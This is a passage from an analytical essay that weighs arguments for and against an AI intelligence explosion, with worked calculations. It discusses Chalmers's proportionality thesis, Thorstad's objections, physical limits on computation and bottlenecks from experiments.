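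Whether progress looks linear also depends on the unit used to measure it, as it does for capability indices. Computer scientist Toby Walsh raises the same difficulty for intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Chollet compares progress in physics over two half-centuries without an agreed unit for measuring it.

Science is also a poor guide because its feedback loop depends on people. A discovery in physics doesn't make the next physicist much cleverer, and training that physicist takes more than 20 years. If AI research produces an AI that is better at AI research, a company can copy it the same day. The outcome then depends on how much further improvement that AI finds. Yudkowsky had already identified this as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), calling it returns on cognitive reinvestment.

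Yudkowsky draws some of his evidence from human evolution. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so brains should have stopped growing once the benefit of an extra gram no longer outweighed the energy it used. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, and Yudkowsky infers that better wiring kept raising the value of extra tissue. The inference is reasonable but weak, since food that was easier to get would also make a larger brain worth having. In addition, evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which may have little to do with the ability to design AI.

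### What Chalmers's argument needs

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave Good's argument for an intelligence explosion a more careful form. He argues that there will be AI as intelligent as people, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon afterwards, and that this will lead to superintelligence. He suggests that a superintelligence might be as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each of the three steps assumes that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

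The second step depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a human brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a person is no smarter than the person. Chalmers thinks machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

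He wrote this before modern language models, which don't fit neatly into his distinction. Learning to imitate human writing resembles copying brains, because a model that imitated people perfectly might still be only about as capable as they are. Reinforcement learning isn't tied to the human level, as AlphaGo Zero showed, but it works best where a computer can check the result. Current methods may therefore go well beyond human ability in mathematics and programming but get much less far in work that needs judgement.

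The third step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, gains fall from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on, and compound to only 21% however many generations follow.

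The total depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is 5% smaller than the one before (10%, then 9.5%, then about 9%), the total approaches a sevenfold increase. If each is 1% smaller, it approaches 17,000-fold. All three sequences have diminishing returns and a ceiling, but only the first rules out a large jump.

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed what he did, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both objections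 are sound and leave the thesis with almost no direct support.

The second objection is weaker against another version of the argument, in which Chalmers avoids the word "intelligence". This version needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about. If the link is weak, programming ability might explode while scientific or political judgement improves much less. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that people or AI systems will choose not to continue.

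### Thorstad's case and the replies to it

Thorstad disputes the strong hypothesis that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than people's. He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that rapid growth normally ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. This example counts against extrapolating growth to infinity, but population would still have grown almost sevenfold from 1900 before levelling off.

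Thorstad argues that research has diminishing returns, and also that ability grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Citing research by Thompson and colleagues, he reports that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

In chess and Go, whether progress looks slow depends on the scale. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 in expected score, while 800 points means about 100 to 1. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's point is stronger for weather, because an extra day of warning is a natural unit of progress.

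Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer recent philosophical critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also present evidence that strong growth in machine learning is plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but rapid, dangerous gains from self-improvement credible.

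Distinguishing very large gains from smaller ones removes much of the disagreement. Thorstad's arguments give good reasons to doubt that self-improvement will quickly make AI thousands of times more capable. They are much weaker against a tenfold improvement, which needs only a few doublings before growth slows.

### Physical limits, limits of the task and limits of the environment

Physical laws cap how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that packing in more of them risks overheating. Those limits apply to today's kind of chip, but the physicist Rolf Landauer derived a more basic one in 1961. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

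The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If the brain passes 10¹⁵ signals between its cells each second, and each is equivalent to 1,000 erasures, it does about one 7,000th of the computing physically possible at that power. These assumptions are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to put the brain near the limit. A data centre can also use a million times more power. Physical limits therefore leave room for far more computing than the brain does, though more computing doesn't guarantee more intelligence.

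Some tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right moves will never lose to a superintelligence. Researchers showed in 2007 that draughts on the standard eight-by-eight board is also a draw if both sides play perfectly. A cleverer player may still win more often against fallible opponents by setting better traps, but can't beat perfect play. Go must have a limit too, and AlphaGo Zero showed that it lies well above the best human players. We therefore can't tell how close people are to a task's limit just from knowing that it has one.

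Forecasting a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially, runs into a different limit. If errors double every two days,

extra days of forecast = 2 × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

Measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, because 1,000 is almost ten doublings. Measurements a million times as accurate extend it by about 40 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the measurements, but can't recover information they don't contain.

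An intelligent agent can sometimes avoid a task that intelligence can't solve. For example, a city can build flood defences without knowing the date of the next storm. Yudkowsky makes this argument about bottlenecks in general, pointing out that the world economy didn't stop growing when it might have run out of wheat. The argument works only if an alternative exists. For an intelligence explosion, the important question is how well a more intelligent researcher can predict which AI designs will work before training them. If even a perfect researcher had to train most designs to find out, extra intelligence would soon stop speeding up the work.

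A score of 100% is the highest a benchmark allows, but its designers can write harder questions. Reaching it is not evidence that intelligence has stopped improving or being useful.

Limits of the environment affect how fast intelligence can produce results. Experiments take time to run, and factories and power plants take time to build. Yudkowsky imagined making AI researchers' minds 1,000 times as fast while they still had to use computers for experiments, and guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. If w is the share of the original time that can't be shortened,

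speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/1,000)

A 50-fold speed-up requires researchers to spend only about 2% of their time waiting for experiments that they can't shorten. If they spend 20% of their time waiting, the speed-up is only fivefold. Yudkowsky expected them to switch to smaller, quicker experiments, which would reduce the waiting. But whether small experiments can replace large ones is unresolved, and the answer also determines how much a shortage of computing power matters.

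Waiting for experiments slows progress but does not limit how far it can go. A laboratory that needs a month for each experiment may still make the same discoveries later. Such delays would be much more likely to prevent an intelligence explosion over a weekend than one over a decade.

### How close a ceiling would have to be

A limit on intelligence would rule out unlimited growth, but it would have to be only slightly above human level to rule out a large jump past that level. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still too hot for a flame-resistant suit to protect anyone. Neither Chollet nor Thorstad gives much evidence that the limit is that low.

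Evolution gives some reason to expect that intelligence greater than ours is possible. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on the energy in food, and use cells that send signals millions of times more slowly than light travels. A computer has none of these constraints. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached the maximum only recently. That could have happened if intelligence depended on one trick that brains had already perfected, but the large differences between people's abilities count against this.

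*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists another of Walsh's objections, that believers in an explosion treat the human level as a special threshold without good reason. The objection applies equally to sceptics who treat it as a ceiling. In Go, AI passed the best human players without any sign of a barrier at that level. But progress in tasks with a clear winner doesn't settle how far a system could surpass the best humans at choosing research questions or running a country. In those areas, missing information may limit people more than lack of intelligence does.

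Even if intelligence had a ceiling exactly at the human level, AI could still become faster and more numerous. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence, as does Chalmers. An AI no cleverer than the best human researcher, but 50 times as fast, could do a year's thinking in about a week. It might never have an idea that no person could have, but it could still transform research in fields where thinking takes longer than experiments.
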